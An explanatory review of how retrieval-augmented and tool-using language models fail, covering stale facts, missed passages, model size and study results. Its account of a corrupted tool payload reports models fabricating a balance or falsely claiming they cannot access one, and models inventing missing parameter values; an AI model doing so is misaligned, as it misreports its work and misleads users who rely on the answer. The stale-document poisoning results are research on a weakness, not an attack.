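# Failure modes of retrieval and tool use in language model systems, and the role of model size

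## What happens between a question and an answer when a model searches or calls a tool?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. It takes text as input, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the input and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Small models have a few billion parameters or fewer, and the largest open ones have more than a trillion. "Model size" here refers only to the number of parameters.

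A language model's weights don't change after training ends. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) therefore call language models "frozen snapshots of world knowledge" in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from its weights alone, and its knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends.

A model's knowledge can run out before its declared cutoff date, or in stages. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the point where scores dropped. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the drop came in September 2023, although OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024 and the model's own answer, when prompted, was September 2021. Scores for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 dropped in two steps almost two years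 apart. *Dated Data* (2024) attributes such gaps partly to the training text, because a web collection labelled with one date contains a good deal of older material. Someone who asks for tax advice may therefore get the rules of 2022 from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023.

Developers let language models look things up because the weights lack information that was too recent, private or rare to be in the training text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages and places them in the model's input. With tool calls, the model writes a structured request, other software executes it, and the result goes into the model's input.

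Lookup has its own failure modes. An answer may rest on information that was once correct but no longer applies. The lookup may return nothing usable or the wrong thing. The same request may give different results on different runs. The confidence an answer expresses may not match how often such answers are right. Each problem can arise at several points, which are easiest to see by following two requests from start to finish.

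### A question about a contract

Suppose an employee types "What is the current notice period in this contract?" into a company's document search. The parties signed the contract in 2021, and clause 14.2 set a notice period of ninety days. A one-page amendment from 2024 replaces "ninety" in clause 14.2 with "thirty", so the right answer is thirty days.

**Splitting.** Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into passages. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest 300 to 500 tokens each, with some overlap and with the headings kept. In our case, the amendment never uses the words "notice period", so a search for them can miss it. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, using a pipeline they built on industry patterns. When they asked why the Philippines is prone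 to typhoons, the search missed the passage with the answer, which referred to the Philippines only as "the country". In the contract collection, a similar miss makes the old clause easier to find than the new one, so the system gives an outdated answer even though the collection contains the current one.

**Indexing.** The software then stores each passage in searchable form, usually as both its words and an embedding, a list of numbers that puts passages of similar meaning close together. It should also store dates. Without them, later steps can't identify the amendment as the newer document, which leads to outdated information. If nobody has indexed the amendment yet, the system will give the outdated answer, "ninety", every time.

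**Query.** Next, the system turns the question into one or more search queries, often by having a language model rephrase it. The rephrasing can drop the word "current" or lose track of which contract "this" refers to, and the lookup then fails because the query is wrong. Models also commonly pick their tokens with some randomness, so the same question may produce different searches on different runs.

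**Ranking.** The retriever scores the stored passages against the query by shared words, similar meaning or both, and a slower model usually re-orders the best candidates. In the textbook's sample code, the retriever returns 200 candidates and eight are kept after re-ordering. A relevant passage can therefore be found and then dropped. Leung and colleagues asked a system which of two defendants had the longer sentence. The search found the passage with the eight-year sentence, but the re-ordering put it below the threshold, and the system named the defendant with the four-year sentence.

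**Filling the input.** The remaining passages go into the model's input next to the question. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates three failures that a final accuracy score does not distinguish: the search returned nothing from the right source, the evidence did not reach the final input, or the evidence was in the input and the answer was still wrong. In the contract example, the search may have missed the amendment, the amendment may have been retrieved and then cut, or it may have been in the input beside the old clause when the model wrote "ninety". Each failure needs a different fix, and better search would not help with the third.

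When the model writes its answer in the final step, nothing forces it to stick to the passages. It may draw on parametric knowledge instead, such as what notice periods usually are. It may also answer when it should abstain because the evidence is insufficient. In one error that Leung and colleagues collected, a system was asked how much a company raised in December 2018. The documents did not cover this, but the system answered, with no sign of doubt, that the company had raised nothing.

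### A request for an account balance

The steps above come in a fixed order, but in an agent, a model runs in a loop and chooses each step based on the results so far. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that builds the input, runs the tools and keeps the loop going. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, most current agents alternate between reasoning, action and observation.

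The benchmark in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) includes a request for the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. The account is fictional, so no model can have the balance in its weights.

**Tool description.** The harness gives the model a description of each available tool, with its name, a sentence or two on its purpose, and a list of parameters (here meaning the blanks to fill in, such as an account number). Descriptions written for human readers can leave out details the model needs. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent test requests to live commercial services. One people-search service returned 28,417 records for the job level "vp" and zero for "vice_president", and reported success both times. The researchers then ran twelve models on ordinary tasks. Where a description only gave examples of the accepted terms, the models missed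 the right term in 88 of 88 attempts. When the researchers put the full list in the machine-readable part of the description, the models missed it in 0 of 89. Using a stronger model did not prevent these failed lookups, so the model alone does not explain every tool error.

**Call.** The model now writes the name of the tool and the values for its parameters. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, states that the application, not the model, executes the call. The model can choose the wrong tool, enter a wrong value or invent one. In one benchmark that Albayaydh and colleagues review, models tended to make up a plausible value when the user had left out a required one, when they should have asked for it. If our user had written "my savings account" without a number, the agent might have made one up and fetched someone else's balance.

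**Payload.** The tool's reply, called the payload, goes into the model's input. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a protocol for connecting models to outside software, defines a standard way to mark a failed call. The tool's server sets the result's "isError" field to true when execution fails. But a payload can have a success status and no usable content, as in Sethi and colleagues' example, where the status is "ok" and the balance is "#Zx!!". A payload may also contain yesterday's balance, which makes the answer outdated, and it may differ between runs for reasons unrelated to the model. Li and colleagues sent one service the same query twice and got 3,216,043 records, then 3,216,042.

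**Reply.** With "#Zx!!" in its input, the model can do four things, in the classification of Sethi and colleagues:

- report honestly that the service returned an unreadable value;
- decline for a false reason, such as not being able to access balances, when the tool does exactly that;
- pass on the value with a warning that it may be corrupted;
- fabricate, by giving a made-up figure such as $4,182.30 or by presenting "#Zx!!" as the balance.

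The honest report is the correct behaviour, even though it doesn't give the user a balance. A test that checks only for the right number would score it the same as the made-up figure. Only one of the 5,111 replies in the experiments included a warning, so when a reply did contain a value, its wording gave the user almost no indication of how far to trust it.

The model may also write another call instead of a reply. The loop then repeats, and a bad payload becomes part of the input for every later step.

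### What else differs between a small model and a large one

To test whether a larger model would get the contract or the balance right more often, one would ideally compare two models that differ only in parameter count. Such pairs are rare, and models of different sizes tend to differ in four other ways.

Release date is the most common confounder in comparisons of model size. By one estimate, capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, so a model with 7 billion parameters from 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on standard benchmarks. Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that this holds for skills such as reasoning and following instructions but not for facts. A model can't work out a founding year by reasoning, so it has to store the year in its weights, which hold an estimated 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, roughly.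 Across 100 open models with known release dates, accuracy on obscure facts rose by 0.0013 a month with size held constant, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with the 0.0129 that the doubling would have predicted. Whether an old large model outperforms a new small one can therefore depend on whether the test relies more on recall or on skill.

Training method and training data come next. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the quality of recall with

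quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the parameter count, S the number of published works on the topic, σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the Greek letters α, β and γ constants fitted to the data. The two quantities explain 60% of the variation across four developers' series of models, and 74 to 94% within a single series. Some of that difference presumably reflects how each developer trains its models, although with three to six models per series a close fit is not hard to get. Training also decides how readily a model declines to answer. Li estimates that refusals can hide tens of percentage points of knowledge in heavily safety-tuned models.

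Many models can write out intermediate reasoning steps before answering, and users can often set how much reasoning a model does. Smith and colleagues left reasoning variants out of their main comparison. More reasoning does not reliably improve accuracy. Albayaydh and colleagues report that in one large evaluation of agents, with over 21,000 runs, higher reasoning settings lowered accuracy in most of the runs studied.

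Quantization is the hardest of the four to detect from outside. It stores each weight with fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, which makes the model cheaper to run without changing the parameter count. Two services can offer "the same" model at different precision. Li cites one study in which 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave outputs that differed statistically from those of Meta's own weights. In another study Li cites, tests on output text had a success rate of only about 50% at detecting quantization.

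Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so a model's parameter count can mean either the total or the number active per token. According to Li, the total predicts factual knowledge better than the active number does. Developers of most closed models publish neither.

The usual remedy is a same-family comparison, which uses models of different sizes from one developer's series. This keeps the other differences between the models small but doesn't remove them. For example, in Google's Gemma 3 series, Pęzik and colleagues detected the last drop in January 2024 for the model with 4 billion parameters and in May 2024 for the one with 27 billion.

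### Fewer errors, or less visible ones

"Does a larger model fail less?" combines two questions. A larger model *reduces* errors if it fails on fewer tasks. It *conceals* errors if it states a wrong answer as fact in a larger fraction of the tasks it still fails. That fraction is the silent share of failures. The other failures are visible, such as an error message, an abstention or obvious nonsense. A larger model can both reduce and conceal errors, as in these invented numbers.

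| Invented example, 100 tasks each | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | 60 | 80 |
| Failures | 40 | 20 |
| Visible failures | 30 | 8 |
| Wrong answers stated as fact | 10 | 12 |
| Silent share of failures | 25% | 60% |

B makes half as many errors as A. But if a colleague correctly handles every task on which the system visibly fails, 12 errors remain with B and 10 with A.

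The silent share should not be used alone, though. If B had stated only 6 wrong answers as fact, its share would still have been higher than A's, at 30%, even though it had fewer unnoticed errors (6 compared with 10). Even with the numbers in the table, a single confident answer from B is slightly less likely to be wrong, since 12 of B's 92 stated answers are wrong (13%), compared with 10 of A's 70 (14%).

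Published results conflict on the effect of model size. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) used Pythia, a series of older open models trained in the same way on the same data, which makes the comparison unusually clean. The larger models recalled more facts, but their failures were less often repetition, which a reader would spot, and more often made-up answers. On questions with no correct answer, the proportion of invented answers rose from about 15% in models below one billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. In tests of Gemma 3 by Pęzik and colleagues, the smaller model was more likely to answer questions about events after Gemma 3's last detected drop. The 4-billion model declined 12.6% of these questions, and the 27-billion model declined 46.1%.

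Answer length may also matter. In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), larger models make fewer factual errors at the start of an answer, but their error rate rises faster as the answer goes on, so tests with one-line answers and tests with long ones could rank the same two models differently. All three experiments measured parametric knowledge, meaning what a model learned in training, and none gave the models documents to search or records to look up.

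## Why do outdated facts survive when current ones are available?

The company in the contract example has the 2024 amendment on file, but its search system may still answer "ninety days". On topics that change, search results disagree far more often because some are old than because some are false. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions from datasets known to produce disagreeing sources. Experts attributed 62 of the disagreements to outdated information and 5 to misinformation. These counts depend on which questions the researchers chose, so they are not a rate for web search in general. The researchers argue that when some sources are outdated, a system should prefer the up-to-date one, as a person would.

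### Weights, document indexes and stored notes

Outdated facts can sit in a model's weights, in a document index or in the notes that an agent keeps.

A model can have the current fact and still answer with an outdated one. Training text covers many years, so it names a football team's former coach as well as the current one, and models retain both versions, according to *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026). *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) uses the term "parametric temporal conflict" for cases where both answers are plausible to the model. It counts a case only if the model gives the newer answer a fair probability when the question includes a time cue, a sign that the model has the current fact.

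An index holds outdated facts because people rarely remove a document when they add a newer one. Often they can't remove it because parts of it still apply. For example, a company that amends one word of a 2021 contract still needs the original for the rest of the terms.

Notes go out of date because an agent adds to them as it works. If a user mentions flying with Delta in March and switching to United in June, a simple memory stores both sentences. (A tool can also return an old value in its payload, which puts the model in the same position.)

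### Why search ranks the old version first

A retriever scores how well a passage matches the question, and a passage matches just as well after it becomes outdated. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days", where both versions are almost equally similar to the question. Embedding models contribute to this because their training doesn't teach them to make temporal distinctions, according to *TEMPS* (2026).

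In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) measured how often search ranks an outdated statement first, using 468 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. Suppose a memory stores "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies", and someone asks which team Sagan plays for now. Search by similar meaning ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of such questions, and BM25, a standard formula for scoring shared words, did so for 59.2%. The memory held 995 statements, a little over two per fact, so picking randomly among the statements about the right subject would have done about as well.

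In *TimelyRAG* (2026), adding the date to the query lowered BM25's retrieval score from 0.209 to 0.149. Filtering the documents by the correct date raised the score to 0.332, but that filter used information a real system would not have.

Sorting by date works better, but it doesn't reliably lead to correct answers. When Murshed took the two best matches and put the more recent one first, the current version came first for 92.5% of the questions, but the old version was still in the model's input. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, answered 32.9% of the questions correctly after the sorting, down from 55.8%. GLM-4.6, another open model, improved only from 61.1% to 67.7%.

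To isolate the cause, Murshed compared two setups that returned the same top statement for every question, but only one of them returned old versions of the fact below it. Qwen2.5-14B answered 32.7% of questions correctly with the old versions present and 98.3% without them. GLM-4.6 answered 68.4% and 97.9% correctly. A developer who checked only the top search result would see no difference between the two setups. Sorting the passages by date lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by 22.9 points, but reversing that order raised it by 13.9 points, so the model seems to favour what comes last.

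The easiest fix was to print the year next to each statement. Qwen2.5-14B then answered 98.3% of questions correctly, whether or not the old versions were present.

Dates work this well here because the newest statement in Murshed's data is always the current one. *When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026) tests what happens when it isn't, using 130 changes from software projects, each from an old value A to a new value B. A memory system that retires a value when a contradicting one arrives reached 98.5% accuracy. But when Yadav then gave it the old statement again, as happens when an agent opens an old file, the system treated A as a new change and accuracy fell to 10.8%.

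A rule against reviving retired values brought accuracy back to 97.7%, but it fails when a project really does return to an old value. Yadav proves that no fixed rule based on the order of mentions can handle both real returns and repeats of outdated values. Suppose the mentions come in the order A, B, A. Either someone reread an old file and B is current, or someone restored the old setting and A is current. The order is the same in both cases, so the rule gives the same answer and is wrong in one of them. To tell the cases apart, the system needs the source of the last mention.

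### When a document contradicts what the model knows

In the cases so far, the text contained both the outdated fact and the current one. Often, too, the model knows the current fact but the search returns only the outdated one.

Earlier experiments used invented errors. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, altered the answers in documents and gave them to six models. Where the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-3.5 adopted the document's answer in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 61% and Claude Opus in 31%. Models adopted an altered answer less often when it was further from the truth or when they had given their own answer a high probability. The effect of distance suggests that models are more likely to adopt outdated facts than wilder errors, because outdated facts were once true and so tend to be plausible.

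Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested real facts that had gone out of date. They collected 317 knowledge reversals, or points where the correct answer changed, and checked them against dated official sources. Of these, 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. Each "document" contains only a header with a year and a line with the recommendation that applied then.

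The researchers count an answer as poisoned only if the model was right without retrieval and wrong after reading the outdated document:

poisoning rate = (right without the document, wrong with it) / (right without the document)

A model that answers 50 questions correctly on its own and then gets 20 of those wrong has a rate of 40%. The rate excludes questions the model got wrong on its own.

The study covers 12 models, but all 12 took only a medical test without documents. They scored 88 to 100% on reversals that were years old and 61 to 90% on recent ones. Within a model family, larger models did better on the recent reversals. Qwen2.5-72B scored 70% against 61% for the 7B model, and Llama-3.1-70B scored 74% against 64% for the 8B model.

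The main poisoning result comes from two small models on medical questions. With a neutral header and no instruction to trust the document, one outdated document flipped 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers (53 questions) and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's (51 questions). When the prompt told the model to follow the documentation over its prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. In each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none. Developers have a reason to write such instructions, since they want answers that stick to their documents.

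When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the outdated documents with current ones on all 87 medical questions, no right answer became wrong. This suggests that the damage comes from outdated content, not from adding a passage.

Greater knowledge did not stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from abandoning correct answers in medicine. It answered 92 to 100% of the questions correctly on its own, depending on the domain, but gave up 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing one outdated document. It gave up a much smaller share in the other domains, where the samples were smaller: 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

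For the comparison by size, the researchers used the prompt with the instruction to follow the document.

| Right answers flipped | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39 of 51 (76%) | 34 of 55 (62%) | 17 of 48 (35%) | 20 of 37 (54%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47 of 55 (85%) | 33 of 54 (61%) | 12 of 48 (25%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 of 56 (66%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 11 of 38 (29%) | 20 of 48 (42%) |
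| Llama-3.1-70B | 58 of 64 (91%) | 26 of 75 (35%) | 7 of 42 (17%) | 21 of 51 (41%) |

Ahmed and colleagues find no systematic effect of model size. Both large models did worse than their smaller counterparts in medicine but better in software. In medicine, the larger Llama model started with more right answers than the smaller one (64 against 56) but kept fewer (6 against 19). In these runs, however, the header labeled the outdated document as the most current one, and the prompt instructed the model to follow it. A model that followed the prompt exactly would be wrong every time, so the rates may partly measure instruction-following.

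Pham and Tran (2026) show in *Don't Pick a Winner* that telling models to distrust documents doesn't solve the problem either. In their argument, a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, and π is the share of documents that are right. A system that always follows the document scores π − (1 − π) = 2π − 1 on average. A system that always answers from its weights, and is right with probability m, scores 2m − 1 regardless of the documents. Following the document is therefore better when π is greater than m and worse when it is smaller. Pham and Tran prove more generally that the score of any fixed rule is a straight line in π, and that the best achievable score is a convex curve that lies on or above every such line. For outdated facts, π depends on how well someone maintains the collection, and the model can't infer π from a single question.

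Their experiments also suggest that models often fail to use what they know once they have read a document. When given wrong contexts for questions they could answer without any, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered correctly in only 8.2% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 12.0%, although the prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge. When the models first wrote down what they knew as separate notes, the figures rose to 67.0% and 32.2%.

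### Telling the model when the evidence expired

A document can be right for one date and wrong for another. A memo that relies on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which US courts deferred to federal agencies, was sound until the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. Ahmed and colleagues use the term "temporal applicability" for whether evidence still holds when the question is asked.

The test used 50 reversals with a known expiry date. Each model received the same old evidence, question, answer options and instructions twice, and only the evaluation date changed, from before the expiry to after it. The score is how often the model gave the old answer while it was valid, minus how often it gave that answer afterwards. A perfect model scores 100 points, and one whose answers don't change with the date scores 0.

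| Gap in points | Dates only | Expiry stated in a sentence | Expiry stated in a table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The low scores with dates alone partly reflect missing information, since a document's date doesn't show when, or whether, its advice changed. A lawyer who had never heard of the 2024 ruling would fail the same test. When the expiry is stated, the models only have to compare two dates, and the large ones do that almost perfectly. The small models mostly fail to switch to the current advice even then, which is more worrying for anyone who runs them.

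As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token at each layer. To see how the evaluation date affects the answer, the researchers copied the numbers at that date from the prompt with valid evidence into the otherwise identical prompt with expired evidence. The model's preference between the two answers moved back toward the old one by 23.08 logits in Qwen2.5-72B and 7.82 in Llama-3.1-70B. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. Copying the numbers at the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, moved the preference by only 0.04 and 0.03 logits.

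At the first layer, this swap is close to retyping the date, so an almost complete transfer is expected. Where the effect appears later is more informative. About 75% of it had reached the point of decision by layer 39 in Llama, and 80% by layer 63 in Qwen. The attention heads involved (components that move information between tokens) also contributed when the models compared ordinary dates or checked a number against a threshold. The models therefore seem to use a general ability to compare, which needs a stated expiry date. The evidence is narrow. It covers at most 20 reversals per model, all chosen because the model already behaved as expected on them.

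A model may also be misled by a document it can recognise as outdated. When asked only to judge the documents, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When a separate prompt told it to follow the same outdated documents, it gave wrong answers to 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly on its own (the 66% reported above).

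The remaining option is to remove old documents before the model reads them. Ahmed and colleagues built a re-ranker that scores each document as

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × (1 if the text contains explicit supersession language)

where recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the index to 1 for the newest. With correct dates, it lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine. More than half of the answers were still poisoned afterwards. Without dates, the changes ranged from 4.0 points better to 1.1 worse, none statistically significant. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document, which is worse than plain search.

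### A stale note with a newer date

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, instead gave the old fact a newer date. They tested four models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In a typical scenario, an agent has to report to a meeting room. The prompt includes a calendar entry, which is always correct and lists Room B, and a stored note that lists Room A. Without the note, every model chose the right action at least 98% of the time.

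The researchers then made the note more plausible in steps, for example by making it look more recent. The table shows how often the model acted on the stale note.

| Model | Level 0: plain stale note | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3: most plausible, dated newer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19% | 48% | 43% | 63% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 43% | 45% | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 9% | 83% | 93% |
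| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 2% | 94% | 100% |

Neither model was consistently safer. The 8B model never followed a plain stale note but always followed a newer-dated stale note, while the 0.6B model followed the newer-dated one in 63% of cases.

Hu and Ramachandran varied four features of the note in all 16 combinations to find out which was responsible. A newer date raised reliance on the note by 26 points in the 0.6B model and 56 points in the 8B model. Removing the label that marked the text as a note raised reliance by 23 to 39 points, with no clear trend by size. An official-sounding source added 11 to 14 points at every size. Placing the stale note first raised reliance by 22 points in the 0.6B model and lowered it by 11 points in the 8B model.

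Following the note with the newer date may not be a mistake. People who find two dated records usually trust the later one, as Cattan and colleagues recommend. The models here had no live calendar to check, only a dated entry under a heading for current context. In a separate test, the larger models read the dates correctly, and they switched to the note as soon as it was one day newer. They seem to be consistently applying a sensible rule, which the 0.6B model applies less reliably.

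This objection is right about the models' reasoning, but only for notes with no label. When the researchers put the label back, the jump at one day disappeared, although the dates were the same. So a model can weigh the kind of source against the date if the text makes the kind of source clear. Much of the problem then comes from a memory that stores a value under a fresh date without recording its origin, though the agent still goes to the wrong room. An agent can easily create such a memory when it rereads an old file, as in Yadav's experiment, and saves what it found.

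Hu and Ramachandran tested two fixes. One adds metadata giving each item's source and time. The other, pre-resolution, removes the old item before the model sees it.

| Accuracy | No markings | With metadata | Old item removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 49% | 79% | 95% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43% | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 95% | 100% |

Metadata helped every model, but the two larger ones gained most, so a team using a very small model has to resolve conflicts between outdated and current facts beforehand. Telling the models to prefer the newest authoritative source helped little and sometimes made things worse. Reasoning before answering didn't help either. In tests where the stale note was the only source, reasoning raised the 0.6B model's reliance on it from 92% to 99%, and the 8B model stayed at 100%.

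Removing the old item is harder in practice than in this experiment, where the researchers knew which item was old. A real system has to detect that two statements concern the same fact. Murshed tested a memory that overwrites the old statement when it finds the same full name in the new one. This memory returned the current version first for 97.2% of questions when every statement used the full name. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the figure fell to 16.9%.

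A system can also identify outdated facts but fail to use that information when it searches. In Murshed's test, Graphiti, a memory tool in commercial use, correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid. Its default search did not use these marks, and it returned the current fact first only 34.7% of the time. When valid facts were ranked ahead of invalid ones, this rose to 83.3%.

### Updates that the model has and does not use

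People often reveal a change without announcing it. A user tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. Nothing in the second message contradicts the first, yet the assistant should stop planning bike commutes. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios of this kind inside long conversation histories and asked three kinds of question about each:

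- directly, whether the old fact still holds ("does the user still commute by cycling?");
- with the old fact as a premise ("since the user rides every day, can you create a maintenance plan?");
- as a request that depends on the new fact without mentioning it ("can you suggest a commute plan for this week?").

The best model in the test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. When the new message concerned the same attribute as the old one, such as a new flat in another city, the model answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but rejected a false premise only 30% of the time. Scenarios like the broken leg, where one change makes another fact obsolete, were harder on all three kinds of question.

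In the study's one same-family comparison, Qwen3.5-27B scored 31.3% and Qwen3.5-9B scored 14.6%. The gap was largest on direct questions about the same attribute, where the larger model scored 76% and the smaller one 36%. On false premises, the larger model scored only 4%, compared with 1% for the smaller one.

Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested. For direct questions, it retrieved the new evidence in 77.5% of cases but ranked the old evidence first in 88.2%. When new evidence arrived, LightMem often retrieved the old entry too, but marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. The researchers' own prototype, CUPMem, identifies which older notes a new message makes invalid when storing that message. With the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem scored 68.0%, compared with 8.7% when the model read the whole conversation.

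In STALE, a model has to work out that something changed. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) removed that difficulty by numbering the statements and explaining in the prompt that higher numbers are newer and replace older ones. For each of 74 questions, the study used two sets of four statements. One set contained the newest fact and three unrelated statements. The other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the obsolete version of the fact.

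Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B both answered every question correctly with the unrelated statements. With the obsolete statement, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and all 50 new errors repeated the obsolete value. On a broader set of 100 questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy also fell from 45% to 32% when it read 512 tokens of search results instead of 64, although the newest fact was present every time.

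The design probably inflates the effect, because the updates are fictional and often contradict common knowledge. One update changes the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* from Pierre Beaumarchais, who wrote the play, to Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be recalling its training data rather than using the older note, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

### Where the results on size agree and conflict

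The studies agree most when the text makes clear which fact is current. Larger models gained more from a stated expiry date in Ahmed and colleagues' experiments and from metadata in Hu and Ramachandran's. Poikarayil and colleagues found a similar result, though their two models differ in generation as well as size.

Hu and Ramachandran suggest that larger models read such cues more accurately and therefore follow misleading ones more. Their check on Meta's Llama models partly supports this. Putting a newer date on the stale note raised reliance on it by 6 points in the 1B model, 53 in the 3B model and 41 in the 8B model. The effect was much stronger in the two larger models than in the 1B model, but it did not increase from 3B to 8B.

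Larger models also seem to favor whatever comes last in the input. In *ConflictBank*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave models one piece of evidence that matched their knowledge and one that contradicted it. When the contradicting piece came last, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept its own answer in 56% of cases, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so in 39%. In Hu and Ramachandran's tests, the larger Qwen3 and Llama models relied less on a stale note when it came first. If a system has to show a model both versions, putting the current one last is probably safer.

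Results on model size conflict when the text offers no helpful cue. Su and colleagues found that larger models in a series followed contradicting evidence more often. Ahmed and colleagues found no consistent difference, and in the Qwen3 experiment the larger models were less likely to follow a plain stale note. The studies disagree partly because they define "conflict" differently. In the Qwen3 experiment, the current value was in the prompt, while in Ahmed and colleagues' study it was only in the weights. Su and colleagues used invented claims, and the ones they class as temporal have future dates, such as Elon Musk running Google in 2035, so they provide little evidence about outdated text.

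The studies differ in which models they count as large. Qwen3-8B is the largest model in Hu and Ramachandran's experiment and reaches 95% with metadata. Qwen2.5-7B, which is almost the same size but a generation older, is one of the small models in Ahmed and colleagues' study and mostly fails to use a written-out expiry date. This comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but STALE provides a cleaner one. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored 2.6% there, while Qwen3.5-9B, which is more than a year newer and about an eighth of the size, scored 14.6%.

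## What happens when a search misses the evidence?

In most of the experiments on outdated facts, the model had some version of the fact available, and the result depended on which version it used. A search can also miss the one passage the model needs. The model then has to detect that the passage is missing and either search again or respond that it can't answer. If it does neither, it bases its answer on whatever the search found.

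### How keyword search ranks a passage

BM25 scores a passage by the query words it contains. Each query word gets a weight, which is higher if few passages contain the word. The formula then counts how often the word occurs in the passage, with each repeat adding less than the one before, and corrects for length, because a long passage contains more words of every kind. A passage's score is the sum, over all words in the query, of

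w × f × (a + 1) / (f + a × (1 − b + b × L))

where f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length divided by the average length, and a and b are constants, commonly 1.2 and 0.75. The weight w is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)) for a word that occurs in n of the collection's N passages.

Suppose the company with the amended contract has 1,000 passages of equal length. The word "notice" occurs in 50 of them and "period" in 100, so their weights are 2.99 and 2.30. A search for "notice period" produces these scores.

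| Passage | "notice" | "period" | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clause 14.2 (2021): "… by giving notice. The notice period is ninety days." | 2 | 1 | 6.4 |
| Staff handbook: "During the trial period, read the notice in the lobby." | 1 | 1 | 5.3 |
| Amendment (2024): "In clause 14.2, replace 'ninety' with 'thirty'." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The amendment holds the right answer and scores zero. At least 100 passages rank above it, among them the one about the lobby.

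The usual measure of such misses is recall at k, the share of all relevant passages that appear among the top k results. Our question has two relevant passages, the clause and the amendment. If the top ten contain only the clause, recall at 10 is 50%, and the system still answers "ninety". Raising k far enough to include the amendment would give the model more than 100 other passages to read, and longer search results lowered accuracy in Poikarayil and colleagues' test.

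### How embeddings rank a passage

The software compares a passage's embedding with the query's by multiplying each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adding up the products. In a simplified example, each list has only two numbers, one for how much a text concerns ending a contract and one for how much it concerns edits to a document. The query might be (1, 0), clause 14.2 (0.96, 0.28), a guide to redrafting dismissal letters (0.80, 0.60) and the amendment (0.28, 0.96). The scores are then 0.96, 0.80 and 0.28, and the amendment comes last again.

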